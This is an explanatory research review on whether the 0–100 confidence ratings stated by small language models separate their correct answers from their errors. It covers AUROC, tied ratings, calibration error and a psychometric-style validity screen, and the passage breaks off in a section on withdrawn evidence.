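# Does the 0–100 confidence stated by small instruction-tuned language models separate their right answers from their wrong ones?

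## What does it mean for stated confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones?

A language model that answers a question can also give a number for how likely its answer is to be correct. Researchers call this verbalised confidence. This report covers ratings from 0 to 100 given by small models, which have roughly 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). Many of these models fit on a home computer. The ratings are useful if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones, because a user can then rely on the high-rated answers and check the others.

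The confidence that small models state usually separates their right answers from their wrong ones only weakly, sometimes not at all, and the degree of separation depends on how one asks. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.527 to 0.683 for seven small models on trivia questions, with about nine in ten ratings at 95 or above. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.498 to 0.806 for 33 models, most of them much larger, on multiple-choice exam questions. The lowest was for Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with one billion parameters.

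### Getting a number out of a small model

Developers first train a language model to continue text, which produces a base model. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests and suitable responses so that it follows directions such as "answer, then rate your answer". Models more or less need this step to give confidence ratings. While preparing the trivia test, Cacioli dropped a planned hypothesis about the base version of Meta's Llama 3 8B because that version produced no confidence ratings when left to continue a question.

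People run small models on their own machines to keep documents private and avoid paying per question. Modest hardware is enough. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, ran models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from compressed files of 5 to 7 gigabytes, on one consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The drawback is lower accuracy. Most of the models in the trivia test got between 59% and 76% of the questions right, so a confidence rating that flagged the wrong answers would be very useful.

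The request can be a single sentence, such as the one used in the trivia test: "After your answer, state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100." A short program called the parser then searches the output for the answer and the number, and a scoring step compares the answer with a key. Some outputs contain no number or give it in a form the parser misses. The parse rate is the share of outputs in which the parser finds both an answer and a number.

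Parsing sounds like a clerical matter, but it can manufacture a result. In the first version of the atlas, the parser filled in 50 whenever it found no rating. For GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, that happened on 980 of 1,500 questions. Cacioli at first reported an AUROC of 0.530 and described the model's ratings as anomalous. With the filler values gone, the 518 genuine responses gave 0.800. (They are only a third of the questions, and probably not a random third, so 0.800 isn't a clean estimate for the whole set either.)

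Most of these tests use greedy decoding, which means the model always outputs the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so the same prompt always gives the same output. Sampling instead draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Cacioli chose greedy decoding to keep sampling noise out of the ratings, but conceded that many real deployments use sampling. Greedy output also doesn't show how much more probable the chosen rating was than the alternatives. If "95" is the most probable rating on every question, the output is always 95, even if its lead over the next rating is large on some questions and tiny on others.

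Asking a model to state its confidence is only one way to estimate it. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods into five groups: training a classifier on the model's internal activations, averaging the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence, asking a yes-or-no question and reading off the probability of "Yes", drawing several answers and measuring how well they agree, and asking for a rating in words or numbers. Asking for a rating is appealing largely because it needs no training data, repeated runs or access to the model's weights.

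A better argument for using stated confidence is that token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. If a true claim has twenty good phrasings, each one may have a low probability. A stated rating is at least supposed to be about the claim.

### Answering, and judging the answer

Psychologists were asking people for confidence ratings long before there were computers to ask. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, trace the practice back to Peirce and Jastrow in the nineteenth century. They also quote an early experimenter, Henmon, who found that confidence and accuracy went together on the whole but that confidence was "not a reliable index of accuracy". (Metacognition is the field's word for the ability to judge one's own thinking.)

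Psychologists settled on a framework from signal detection theory, which describes how an observer decides from noisy evidence whether, say, a faint tone is present. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well the observer can tell tone from silence, from the criterion, which is how readily the observer answers "yes". An observer who always answers "yes" catches every tone but has no sensitivity, because they give the same answer when there is silence.

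Deciding about the tone is a Type-1 task, a judgement about the world. Rating one's confidence in that decision is a Type-2 task, a judgement about whether one's own answer was correct. For a language model, answering the trivia question is the Type-1 task and giving the 0–100 rating is the Type-2 task.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, and any rating of 90 or more counts as high confidence. "Canberra, 95" is a Type-2 hit, a right answer with high confidence. "Canberra, 40" is a miss, a right answer with low confidence. "Sydney, 95" is a false alarm, a wrong answer with high confidence, which users have most reason to fear. "Sydney, 40" is a correct rejection, because the answer is wrong and the model gave it low confidence. Every measure of Type-2 performance is calculated from how often these four cases occur, or from the same kind of counts with confidence divided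 into more levels.

Sensitivity and criterion have counterparts at this second level. Fleming and Lau distinguish metacognitive sensitivity, which is how far apart the ratings on correct answers and errors are, from metacognitive bias, which is how high the ratings are overall. A timid person whose ratings range over the 40s and 50s may separate right answers from wrong ones as well as a bold person whose ratings range over the 80s and 90s. High ratings are therefore a fault only when they are equally high on errors.

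Rating answers well depends partly on answering well, though. Someone who guesses at random between two options cannot pick out the lucky guesses afterwards, since nothing distinguishes them. Servajean and Servajean (2026) argue in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that one language model may therefore have higher Type-2 sensitivity than another only because it is better at the questions. This applies most strongly to two-choice tasks. Lucky guesses are rare on open trivia questions, so a model could in principle answer badly and still judge well which of its answers are right. When Cacioli used token probabilities to measure confidence in four models, the least accurate (a base model) had the most informative confidence on trivia, so low accuracy does not fully explain poor ratings.

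### Calibration is something else

Much of the research on model confidence has been about calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a model rates a thousand answers at 80, about 800 should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is calculated by grouping answers by rating and averaging the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

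How closely a model's average confidence matches its accuracy has little to do with separation, as two invented models from Cacioli show. One rates every answer 90 and is right 90% of the time, so its ratings match its accuracy but don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The other is right 80% of the time and rates its correct answers 95 and its wrong ones 60, which separates them completely even though its average rating of 88 is too high.

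A model that states 90 for every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. But its wrong answers have the same rating as its right ones, so a user who wants to find the ten wrong answers in 100 has to check all 100.

The 95-or-60 model has an average rating of 88 and an accuracy of 80%, so it is overconfident by 8 points on average. Its ECE is higher, at 16 points, because the answers rated 95 are all correct (a gap of 5 points on four-fifths of the answers) and the answers rated 60 are all wrong (a gap of 60 points on the remaining fifth). Someone choosing by ECE alone would pick the model whose ratings are useless, even though a user of the 95-or-60 model can discard every answer rated 60 and keep eighty answers, all of them right.

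Real models get close to the always-90 case. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 reason step by step through a set of school mathematics problems. It got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. The ECE was 0.064, which looks excellent, but the ratings could not separate right answers from wrong ones because they were all the same.

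Conversely, ratings can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be inaccurate as probabilities. Servajean and Servajean imagine a participant who rates every correct answer at 100% and every wrong one at 99%. Anyone who reads 99% as a probability will be badly misled, because every answer with that rating is wrong. People who read the ratings directly need both separation and accurate probabilities.

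Poor separation is the more serious fault because it is harder to repair. If a model's 60 means "almost certainly wrong", a developer can learn this from questions with known answers and relabel the rating. Relabelling can't help a model that always states 90, because any rule that changes one 90 changes them all. Separation is therefore the more basic thing to check in a small model whose ratings are nearly all at the top of the scale.

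### One answer at a time

Stated confidence has to separate right answers from wrong ones at the "item level", meaning for individual answers. A model can sensibly state lower confidence on hard material, but its ratings still may not show which answers are wrong.

Suppose a model answers 100 geography questions and 100 chemistry questions. It gets 90 of the geography questions right and rates its confidence in each answer at 90. It gets 50 of the chemistry questions right and rates each at 50. These ratings are perfectly calibrated, and they correctly reflect that chemistry is the weaker subject. But a chemistry student can't use them to tell which answers are right, because every chemistry answer has the same rating. When the two subjects are pooled, the AUROC is about 0.74, entirely because of the difference between geography and chemistry. So even a measure built from individual answers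 can pick up topic difficulty if the test mixes easy and hard topics.

Training can produce this pattern. Lin and colleagues taught GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to state its confidence on arithmetic problems. The target confidence for each problem was the model's average accuracy on that type of problem. They acknowledged that the correct answer to 10 × 10 might get a low target because GPT-3 did poorly on most two-digit multiplications. If a model learned those targets exactly, its confidence would be calibrated for each type of problem but would not separate right answers from wrong ones within a type.

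*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) discusses a related ambiguity. A model trained to predict which questions it will answer correctly might only be learning how hard a question is in general. As a partial check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which suggests that the models had learned something beyond general difficulty.

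A decent overall figure can also hide a subject in which the ratings fail. In the atlas, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (not a small model) has an AUROC of 0.712 overall, 0.889 on applied and professional subjects, and 0.485 on natural science. Cacioli warns that most such subject profiles for single models are too noisy to trust, and this run was incomplete. Still, the uncertainty intervals for the two subjects are far apart.

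### Where the expectation came from

The idea of asking a model how sure it is grew out of work that mostly studied larger models and mostly concerned calibration. Kadavath and colleagues studied models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, nearly all without instruction tuning. They showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability of the token "True". That probability distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, and did so better in larger models, but no model wrote out a confidence rating. Putting worked examples in the prompt improved calibration more than AUROC.

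The same year, Lin and colleagues introduced written ratings and the term "verbalized probability". Their GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and needed special training to produce calibrated ratings. They also tried smaller models, including a GPT-3 with 7 billion parameters, but gave up on them because these models were so bad at the arithmetic that a rating of 0% on every answer would have been reasonably calibrated.

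Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, did not use the special training. They studied chat models, which are trained on human preferences, and this tends to worsen the calibration of their token probabilities. They found that the probabilities ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude stated were often better calibrated than the token probabilities, in many cases with half the ECE. The gains were less consistent for Llama 2 70B, the smallest model with a published size in their main comparison.

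They also stated that ECE does not measure separation at all, so they reported a second measure, which is the accuracy on the most confident answers, averaged across different numbers of answers kept. On trivia questions, GPT-4's ECE fell from 0.078 to 0.024 when it stated a probability, and the second measure fell from 0.950 to 0.937. The second measure depends on overall accuracy as well as separation, so it is weak evidence about separation alone, but it gives no sign that asking for a probability made errors easier to find.

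Xiong and colleagues measured both calibration and separation on eight question sets. The models' stated confidence mostly fell between 80 and 100, usually in multiples of five. GPT-4 was by far the best calibrated of the five models, but its average AUROC was only 0.627. The only model that counts as small here, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, averaged 0.525.

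## How is item-level separation measured, and what do tied ratings do to the result?

Vicuna's average AUROC of 0.525 could come from two very different patterns of ratings. The ratings could be spread across the scale and have almost nothing to do with whether the answers are right. Or nearly all of them could be 100, with lower ratings for a handful of answers, most of them wrong. Telling these patterns apart requires looking at the ratings themselves.

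### From a cut point to a curve

A cut point on the 0–100 scale separates high-confidence ratings, which are at or above it, from low-confidence ones. The Type-2 hit rate is the share of right answers rated high-confidence, and the Type-2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers rated high-confidence. A useful cut point has a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate. Lowering the cut point raises each rate or leaves it unchanged.

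Fleming and Lau describe a curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate, using each rating in turn as the cut point. The curve starts at the corner where no answer counts as high-confidence and ends at the corner where every answer does. It is called the Type-2 ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve, and AUROC is the area under it. If the ratings are unrelated to correctness, both rates rise together along the diagonal and the area is 0.5. If every right answer has a higher rating than every wrong one, the curve runs straight up the left side and along the top, and the area is 1.

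This area equals the pairwise chance used so far, which gives half credit for ties. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the pairwise version and chooses AUROC because stated ratings are often badly scaled and AUROC depends only on their order.

### Five hundred answers, pair by pair

Suppose a model answers 500 questions, 400 of them correctly, and uses only two ratings, 100 and 80. Of the 400 right answers, 392 are rated 100 and 8 are rated 80. Of the 100 wrong answers, 85 are rated 100 and 15 are rated 80. So 477 of the 500 answers, or 95.4%, are tied at 100.

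Pairing every right answer with every wrong one gives 40,000 pairs.

| Right answer's rating | Wrong answer's rating | Pairs | Credit per pair | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 5,880 | 1 | 5,880 |
| 100 | 100 | 33,320 | ½ | 16,660 |
| 80 | 80 | 120 | ½ | 60 |
| 80 | 100 | 680 | 0 | 0 |

The credit adds up to 22,600, and 22,600 divided by 40,000 is 0.565. The same sum in proportions is:

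AUROC = 0.98 × 0.15 + ½(0.98 × 0.85 + 0.02 × 0.15) = 0.565

Ties make up 84% of the pairs, and each one counts as 0.5, so they pull the overall result towards 0.5. In the remaining pairs, the right answer has the higher rating nine times out of ten.

So many ratings were 100 that the AUROC could not have been high, however well the model had rated the other answers. Even if all 23 ratings of 80 had fallen on wrong answers, the AUROC would have been only 0.615. The result is also fragile, since it would have dropped to 0.54 if five of the fifteen wrong answers rated 80 had been rated 100 instead. The trivia results are fragile in the same way, as Cacioli attributes their above-chance AUROCs to the 3–13% of ratings that fell below the ceiling.

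When a model uses only two ratings, there is a shortcut. The only cut point that divides the answers is 100, where the hit rate is 0.98 and the false-alarm rate is 0.85. The difference, 0.13, is Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. Writing H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the pair count simplifies:

H(1 − F) + ½[HF + (1 − H)(1 − F)] = ½(1 + H − F) = (1 + J)/2

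That gives 1.13/2, or 0.565 again. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) uses J with its sign reversed, called RBS, in a validity screen for confidence ratings. With three or more distinct ratings, J depends on the cut point, whereas AUROC accounts for all of them.

### The rule for ties

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, state that ties count as one half. *ChainUQ* (2026) and *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) instead print a formula that counts only the pairs in which the right answer's score is strictly higher. Applied literally to the 500 answers, that formula gives 0.147, which falsely suggests that wrong answers usually got higher ratings than right ones. Counting ties as full wins would give 0.983.

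The rule for counting ties can decide the result for stated ratings, but it hardly matters for token probabilities, which rarely tie. Standard software joins the points of the ROC curve with straight lines, which is equivalent to giving each tied pair half credit. The figures in papers that print the strict formula, which gives ties no credit, may well be correct for that reason, but anyone who programs the formula as printed will get a lower value when right and wrong answers share a rating.

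Tied ratings are joined by a straight line on the ROC curve because that matches the average result of breaking the ties at random. A straight line gives the wrong area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy on the remaining answers as a user discards the least confident ones. By convention, that curve ends at 100% accuracy when no answers remain. If a model is right 80% of the time and gives every answer the same rating, its ratings can't help a user discard wrong answers first, so the area should be 0.80. A straight line from 80% to 100% gives 0.90.

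The choice between straight lines and steps changed the ranking of five confidence methods in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), which tested them on Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, over four classification tasks. Sampling several answers and counting how many agreed scored highest with straight lines, at 0.808, but lowest with steps, at 0.683. Stated ratings fell from 0.758 to 0.713, and token probabilities stayed at 0.723.

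Ties also leave a user with few cut points. On a set of film-review sentences, Qwen3-32B used only eight different ratings and gave more than half of its answers a 95. Discarding 23.6% of the answers left 97.9% accuracy. A user who wanted at least 98% had to discard 39.7%, because there was no cut point in between.

### Correlation

A simpler measure is the Pearson correlation between confidence and correctness, with right answers coded as 1 and wrong answers as 0. When the ratings take only two distinct values, this is called the phi coefficient. The correlation for the 500 answers is 0.25.

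Correlation is easy to calculate and shows the direction of the relationship, but it is a poor way to compare models. Fleming and Lau warn that it changes with a person's tendency to give high or low ratings. Correlation also changes with accuracy. If the model had been right 95% of the time, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, phi would have been 0.18 while AUROC stayed at 0.565.

Memory researchers often use a different coefficient, gamma, which leaves out tied pairs. This makes it a poor measure for saturated ratings. Here gamma is (5,880 − 680)/6,560, or 0.79, which makes the model look excellent even though it says 100 on 95.4% of its answers.

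### How precise is the estimate?

Another 500 questions would give a slightly different AUROC. Researchers usually express this uncertainty with a bootstrap interval. A program draws 500 answers at random from the original 500, with replacement, so some answers appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the AUROC of the new set and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

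Kim and Kang used 10,000 draws. To compare two kinds of confidence for the same answers, they calculated the measure for both on each draw and took the interval of the difference. This makes sense because a draw with many awkward questions can move both measures at once.

For the 500 answers, the interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.60. Nearly all of its width comes from the wrong answers, because the false-alarm rate of 85% is based on only 100 of them and is much less certain than the hit rate of 98%, which is based on 400 right answers. Adding 100 wrong answers would narrow the interval to about 0.54 to 0.59, while adding 400 right ones would barely narrow it.

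This makes accurate models hard to test. A model with the same two rates that got 95% of the 500 questions right would have only 25 wrong answers, and its interval would run from roughly 0.49 to 0.64, which includes chance. Cacioli therefore advises planning a test around the expected number of errors instead of the number of questions. (For a very weak model the problem is the other way round, and right answers are the scarce ones.)

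A bootstrap interval doesn't account for grading mistakes. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli found that an automatic scorer had rejected 53% of the answers that human judges accepted from one model, and 26% from another. The scorer often failed when the right answer was part of a longer sentence. After a partial correction, the AUROC of Mistral 7B's token probabilities fell from 0.855 to 0.792, a drop far larger than the sampling error expected from 5,000 questions.

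### Allowing for how well the model answers

AUROC depends on how good the model is at the task, and more data would not change that. Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium on three two-choice tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative. Across models and tasks, the AUROC of the confidence ratings rose with task performance (rank correlation 0.9).

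Psychologists deal with this by using a measure called meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime"). It builds on d′, the standard measure of sensitivity in the Type-1 task. For someone listening for a faint tone:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of tones that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of silences that do. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who says "yes" to 84% of the tones and 16% of the silences has a d′ of about 2.

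The evidence behind the decision also limits how good the confidence ratings can be. For any given d′, signal detection theory predicts the Type-2 ROC curve of an ideal rater, who uses all of that evidence. Meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal rater would need to produce the observed ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives a measure of efficiency, often called the M-ratio. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.4, the M-ratio is 0.7, which Fleming and Lau interpret as losing 30% of the evidence between the decision and the rating.

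Servajean and Servajean found that the ratios for GPT-5 and DeepSeek did not differ significantly between tasks, although their AUROCs did. They also found that Mistral had a higher ratio but a lower AUROC on one task than DeepSeek had on another. Rahnev (2025) compared 17 measures in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* and found none that clearly outperformed the ratio.

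Cacioli argues that this measure can't be used for small language models answering open-ended questions, because those questions don't involve a two-way decision. In the tone task, some trials have a tone and others don't, and the listener says yes or no. A trivia question has no version in which the signal is absent, and the model can give any answer. There is therefore no Type-1 hit rate or false-alarm rate from which to calculate d′, the ratio's denominator.

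A researcher can force the data into this form by treating right and wrong answers as if they were tone and silence, and the confidence level as the response. But d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of correctness against confidence, so their ratio should stay close to 1 whatever the quality of the ratings. The ratio changes when confidence varies more among right answers than among wrong ones, or the reverse. When Cacioli calculated the ratio this way for token probabilities, its rank correlation with this difference in spread was 0.95.

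The ratio may not always be close to 1, though. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, had earlier calculated it for Llama 3 8B on open trivia questions and got values from 0.47 to 1.54. The ratio for arts and literature rose from 0.61 to 1.54 when the model ran with 16-bit numbers instead of a compressed format, but the order of the four subjects by AUROC did not change. Some of the d′ values were small, which makes the ratio unstable because d′ is its denominator. These results do not support using the ratio on open questions.

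Servajean and Servajean accept that relabelling answers as right or wrong may violate the assumptions behind meta-d′, but they prefer the measure wherever it applies. That seems reasonable for true-or-false questions, though Cacioli's objection is hard to answer when the questions are open trivia.

### Counting information instead

Cacioli's replacement is a measure from information theory, based on work that Peter Dayan published in 2023:

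I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right before seeing its rating. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. I(correct; confidence) is the average amount by which the rating reduces that uncertainty. The ratio of I to H is 0 if the ratings don't reduce the uncertainty at all and 1 if they always show whether the answer is right.

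Of the 500 answers, 80% are right, so the initial uncertainty about whether an answer is right is 0.722 bits. Among the answers rated 100, 82% are right, and among those rated 80, 35% are right. Knowing the rating lowers the average uncertainty to 0.688 bits, a reduction of 0.034 bits, or 4.7%.

This calculation needs no two-way decision and no bell curves, but it comes out too high in small samples because chance patterns look like information. To correct for this, Cacioli shuffled the ratings among the answers 2,000 times, which destroys any real connection between them, and subtracted the average information that remained from the original result. The correction is only about 0.2 percentage points in the 500-answer example, but it grows with the number of rating levels because more levels allow more chance patterns.

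Unlike AUROC, the information measure ignores whether the higher ratings go to right or wrong answers. A model that rated all its wrong answers 100 and all its right answers 80 would get a perfect score, because anyone who knew about the reversal could identify every error. In Cacioli's study of token probabilities, the two measures nonetheless ranked the four models in the same order on both question sets.

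### Same score, different ratings

The ECE of the 500 answers is about 19 points, because the answers rated 100 are right only 82% of the time and those rated 80 only 35% of the time. Relabelling 100 as 82 and 80 as 35 brings the ECE almost to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.565 because relabelling doesn't change how any two answers are ranked.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that AUROC stays the same under any relabelling that keeps different ratings different and in order. One such relabelling reduced the ECE of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 0.5B on school science questions from 0.497 to 0.022, while its AUROC remained 0.522. A method that merges ratings can change AUROC because it creates new ties. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the data, cut the number of distinct ratings in Shen's tests from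 about 20 to about 5 on average.

Gemma 3 12B got 89.2% of the same science questions right and had an ECE of only 0.068 without any relabelling, but its AUROC was 0.509. Training can also lower ECE without raising AUROC, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* when they trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibrated confidence.

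An AUROC of 0.5 can have several causes. The model may rate every answer 100, rate every answer 0, or give random ratings. Fully inverted ratings are easy to spot because they give an AUROC of 0, but ratings that are inverted in one subject and correctly ordered in another can average out to 0.5. The cause matters because a different prompt might help a model that always gives 100, while random ratings are best ignored.

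Gemma 3 1B gave a rating of exactly 100 on 96% of exam questions. Its AUROC across all exam questions was 0.498, with an interval of only 0.487 to 0.508. The interval is so narrow partly because of the many tied ratings, so it shouldn't be taken as strong evidence that the model rates at random.

Ratings with the same AUROC can have quite different uses, even when that AUROC isn't 0.5. In the 500-answer example, a user who checks every answer rated below 100 checks 23 answers and finds 15 of the 100 errors. Suppose another model with the same accuracy gives 100 to 55% of its right answers and 42% of its wrong ones, and 80 to the rest. Its J is also 0.13, so its AUROC is also 0.565, but a user who checks every answer it rates below 100 checks 238 answers and finds 58 errors.

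## What does the psychometric validity screen test, and what changed when it was corrected?

A model can give the same rating to 95% of its answers and still have an AUROC of 0.565, so the AUROC alone isn't enough to detect the repetition. Psychologists have a similar problem with questionnaires. Someone who ticks "true" for every item still gets a score on every scale, and the scores can look ordinary even though they carry no information about the person. Questionnaire designers therefore check for such habits before anyone interprets a score, and Cacioli's validity screen applies the same idea to the confidence of language models.

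### The idea from personality testing

The screen draws on two clinical questionnaires, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), now in its third edition, and the Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI). Both include validity scales, which a clinician reads first to decide whether the other scores can be interpreted. Pearson's *MMPI-3 Interpretation Worksheet* (2019) lists the validity scales on its first page, before all the scales for mood, thinking or behaviour.

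A handout from the American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN, 2025) distinguishes random responding from fixed responding, in which people respond the same way whatever the item is about. The MMPI's TRIN scale (True Response Inconsistency) detects fixed responding with 20 pairs of statements opposite in content (University of Minnesota Press, *MMPI-2 Training Slides*, 2015). Somebody who answers "true" to both "I sleep well" and "I sleep badly" (an invented pair) is probably agreeing with everything. Its VRIN scale detects random responding, and a VRIN score above 80 makes the whole profile uninterpretable.

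The PAI has a similar cut-off. Slides from AACN (2018) advise clinicians not to interpret a profile with an inconsistency score above 73. The clinical study *Differentiating Functional Cognitive Disorder from Early Neurodegeneration* also discarded the rest of a participant's MMPI results if the answers looked random or fixed.

Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, applied the idea to 20 large language models and kept the clinical names, which fit only loosely. *Clinical Consultation in the Workplace* explains that in the MMPI, L identifies people who deny common shortcomings and RBS identifies exaggerated memory complaints. In the screen, L concerns confident errors and RBS is unrelated to memory. Cacioli also concedes that the screen's TRIN measures how far one response dominates, whereas the clinical TRIN measures inconsistency.

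A more important limit of the analogy is that a clinician has no answer key for a patient's feelings and has to infer distortion from the pattern of responses. A researcher testing a language model knows which answers are wrong, and can check directly whether confidence goes with correctness. The validity indices for language models are therefore closely related to the measures they are supposed to protect.

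### Four counts and four indices

The screen starts by reducing the ratings to two categories at a cut point. With a cut point of 90, the 500 answers from the earlier example give this table:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence (90 or above) | 392 | 85 |
| Low confidence (below 90) | 8 | 15 |

L is another name for the Type-2 false-alarm rate (the share of wrong answers with high confidence), so it is 0.85 here. Fp is the share of right answers with low confidence, or one minus the hit rate, so it is 0.02. RBS, which is Youden's J with its sign reversed, compares how often the model gives low confidence to right answers and to wrong ones:

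RBS = Fp − (1 − L) = 0.02 − 0.15 = −0.13

A negative RBS means low confidence is more common on wrong answers, as it should be. TRIN is the share of all answers in the larger of the two confidence categories, here 477/500, or 0.954.

A perfect rater has an L of 0, an Fp of 0 and an RBS of −1. A model that is always highly confident has an L of 1 and an Fp of 0, while a model that is never highly confident has an L of 0 and an Fp of 1. Both models have an RBS of 0, so L or Fp is needed to distinguish them.

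### The screen, step by step

Cacioli published the current version, numbered 0.3, in November 2026. It works like this:

1. Remove questions the model didn't answer and any confidence value that the software filled in, and report how many there were.
2. Build the table at a cut point fixed in advance. Calculate an index only if there are at least ten answers in its denominator, so L needs ten wrong answers and Fp needs ten right ones.
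3. Calculate TRIN. A value of 0.95 or more is a warning and has no effect on the verdict.
4. If Fp is 0.50 or more, the model doubts at least half of its right answers. The verdict is Invalid if the 95% interval for Fp also lies above 0.40.
5. If L is 0.95 or more, the model is confident on nearly all its errors. The verdict is Invalid if the interval for L also lies above 0.90.
6. If RBS is above zero, confidence points the wrong way. The verdict is Invalid if the interval for RBS excludes zero.
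7. If none of these problems appears and the whole interval for RBS lies below zero, the verdict is Valid.

All other models are classified as Indeterminate. These include models that cross a threshold but have too few answers to be sure, and models that cross no threshold but whose confidence doesn't measurably track correctness.

The interval requirements keep the screen from failing a model on only a few answers, and they set a minimum number of errors for the test. The screen uses Wilson intervals, a standard choice for proportions. If a model is confident on all *n* of its errors, the lower end of the Wilson interval for L is *n*/(*n* + 3.84), which first exceeds 0.90 when *n* is 35. If L is at the threshold of 0.95, it takes 139 errors for the lower end to exceed 0.90.

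A model that is right 95% of the time makes 35 errors in about 700 questions. Small models make that many much sooner, in about 90 questions for one that gets 60% of trivia questions right.

Two large models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3, each stayed confident on 96% of their errors in one of Cacioli's tests, but they made only 24 and 27 errors. Even 27 confident errors out of 27 would have been too few for a verdict, so both models are Indeterminate.

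### What was wrong with the April version

Cacioli had applied an earlier version of the screen, from April 2026, to the seven small models' ratings on trivia questions, and labelled all seven Invalid. That version first checked whether more than 95% of a model's answers fell on one side of the cut point, or whether the model used fewer than three distinct ratings. If either was true, it labelled the model Invalid and stopped.

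This shortcut fails some excellent models. Suppose a model gets 485 of 500 questions right, rates all of those 100, and rates its 15 wrong answers 0. Nobody could ask for better ratings. But 97% of them are on the high side, so the April verdict is Invalid. In general, the better a model is at answering, the more high ratings it ought to give, and above 95% accuracy the rule would punish it for rating correctly. Version 0.3 has no such rule, and gives this model a Valid verdict, with an RBS of −1. (Even in April, Cacioli's general description of the screen treated a lopsided split as a warning only, so the trivia test used a harsher rule than the document it relied on.)

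Another April rule withheld a verdict if any of the four cells held fewer than five answers. A model that is confident about everything has no wrong answers with low confidence, so the rule blocked a verdict on the pattern the screen was designed to find. It would also have blocked a verdict on a perfect rater, which leaves two cells empty. Replacing the rule with the minimum of ten answers per denominator fixes both cases.

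The April screen's most serious gap was that it had no equivalent of VRIN, the MMPI's check for random responding. It checked for fixed and inverted confidence and passed everything else. Cacioli had tried it on eight simulated policies, including ones that were always confident, never confident, confident only when right, and confident on a random 80% of answers. The screen passed the random 80% policy as Valid, and Cacioli considered this correct, reasoning that a mild bias doesn't remove all variation in the responses.

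But confidence assigned at random is useless however much it varies. A random policy has an L of about 0.80, an Fp of about 0.20 and an RBS that averages zero, so it crosses neither of the first two thresholds. Its RBS falls slightly below zero in about half of samples, which was enough for a Valid verdict under the old rule. When Cacioli replaced the eight fixed policies with a simulation of 2,000 draws, the old rule rated an uninformative random policy Valid in up to half of the draws. The corrected rule requires the whole 95% interval for RBS to be below zero, so a random policy should be rated Valid only about one time in forty.

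The simulation also revealed a mistake in the April results. They listed an RBS of +1, which would mean fully inverted confidence, for the policy that withdraws every answer. The correct value is 0, because that policy withdraws right and wrong answers equally often.

Cacioli also changed how the intervals are calculated. The old formula for RBS gives an interval that is far too narrow when L is 1 or Fp is 0, because it assigns no uncertainty to a share of exactly 0% or 100%. Five confident errors out of five would have looked as conclusive as 500 out of 500. The main thresholds, for L, Fp and RBS, stayed the same.

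### The evidence that Cacioli withdrew

In April, Cacioli presented the screen as already validated. The evidence came from *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), also by Cacioli, in which 20 large models answered 524 questions. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it, and then whether to bet on it. The trivia study cited the result as proof that the screen works. Models with an Invalid verdict had an average AUROC of 0.357, compared with 0.624 for models with a Valid verdict. That is a difference of 2.81 standard deviations, which is very large by the standards of psychology.

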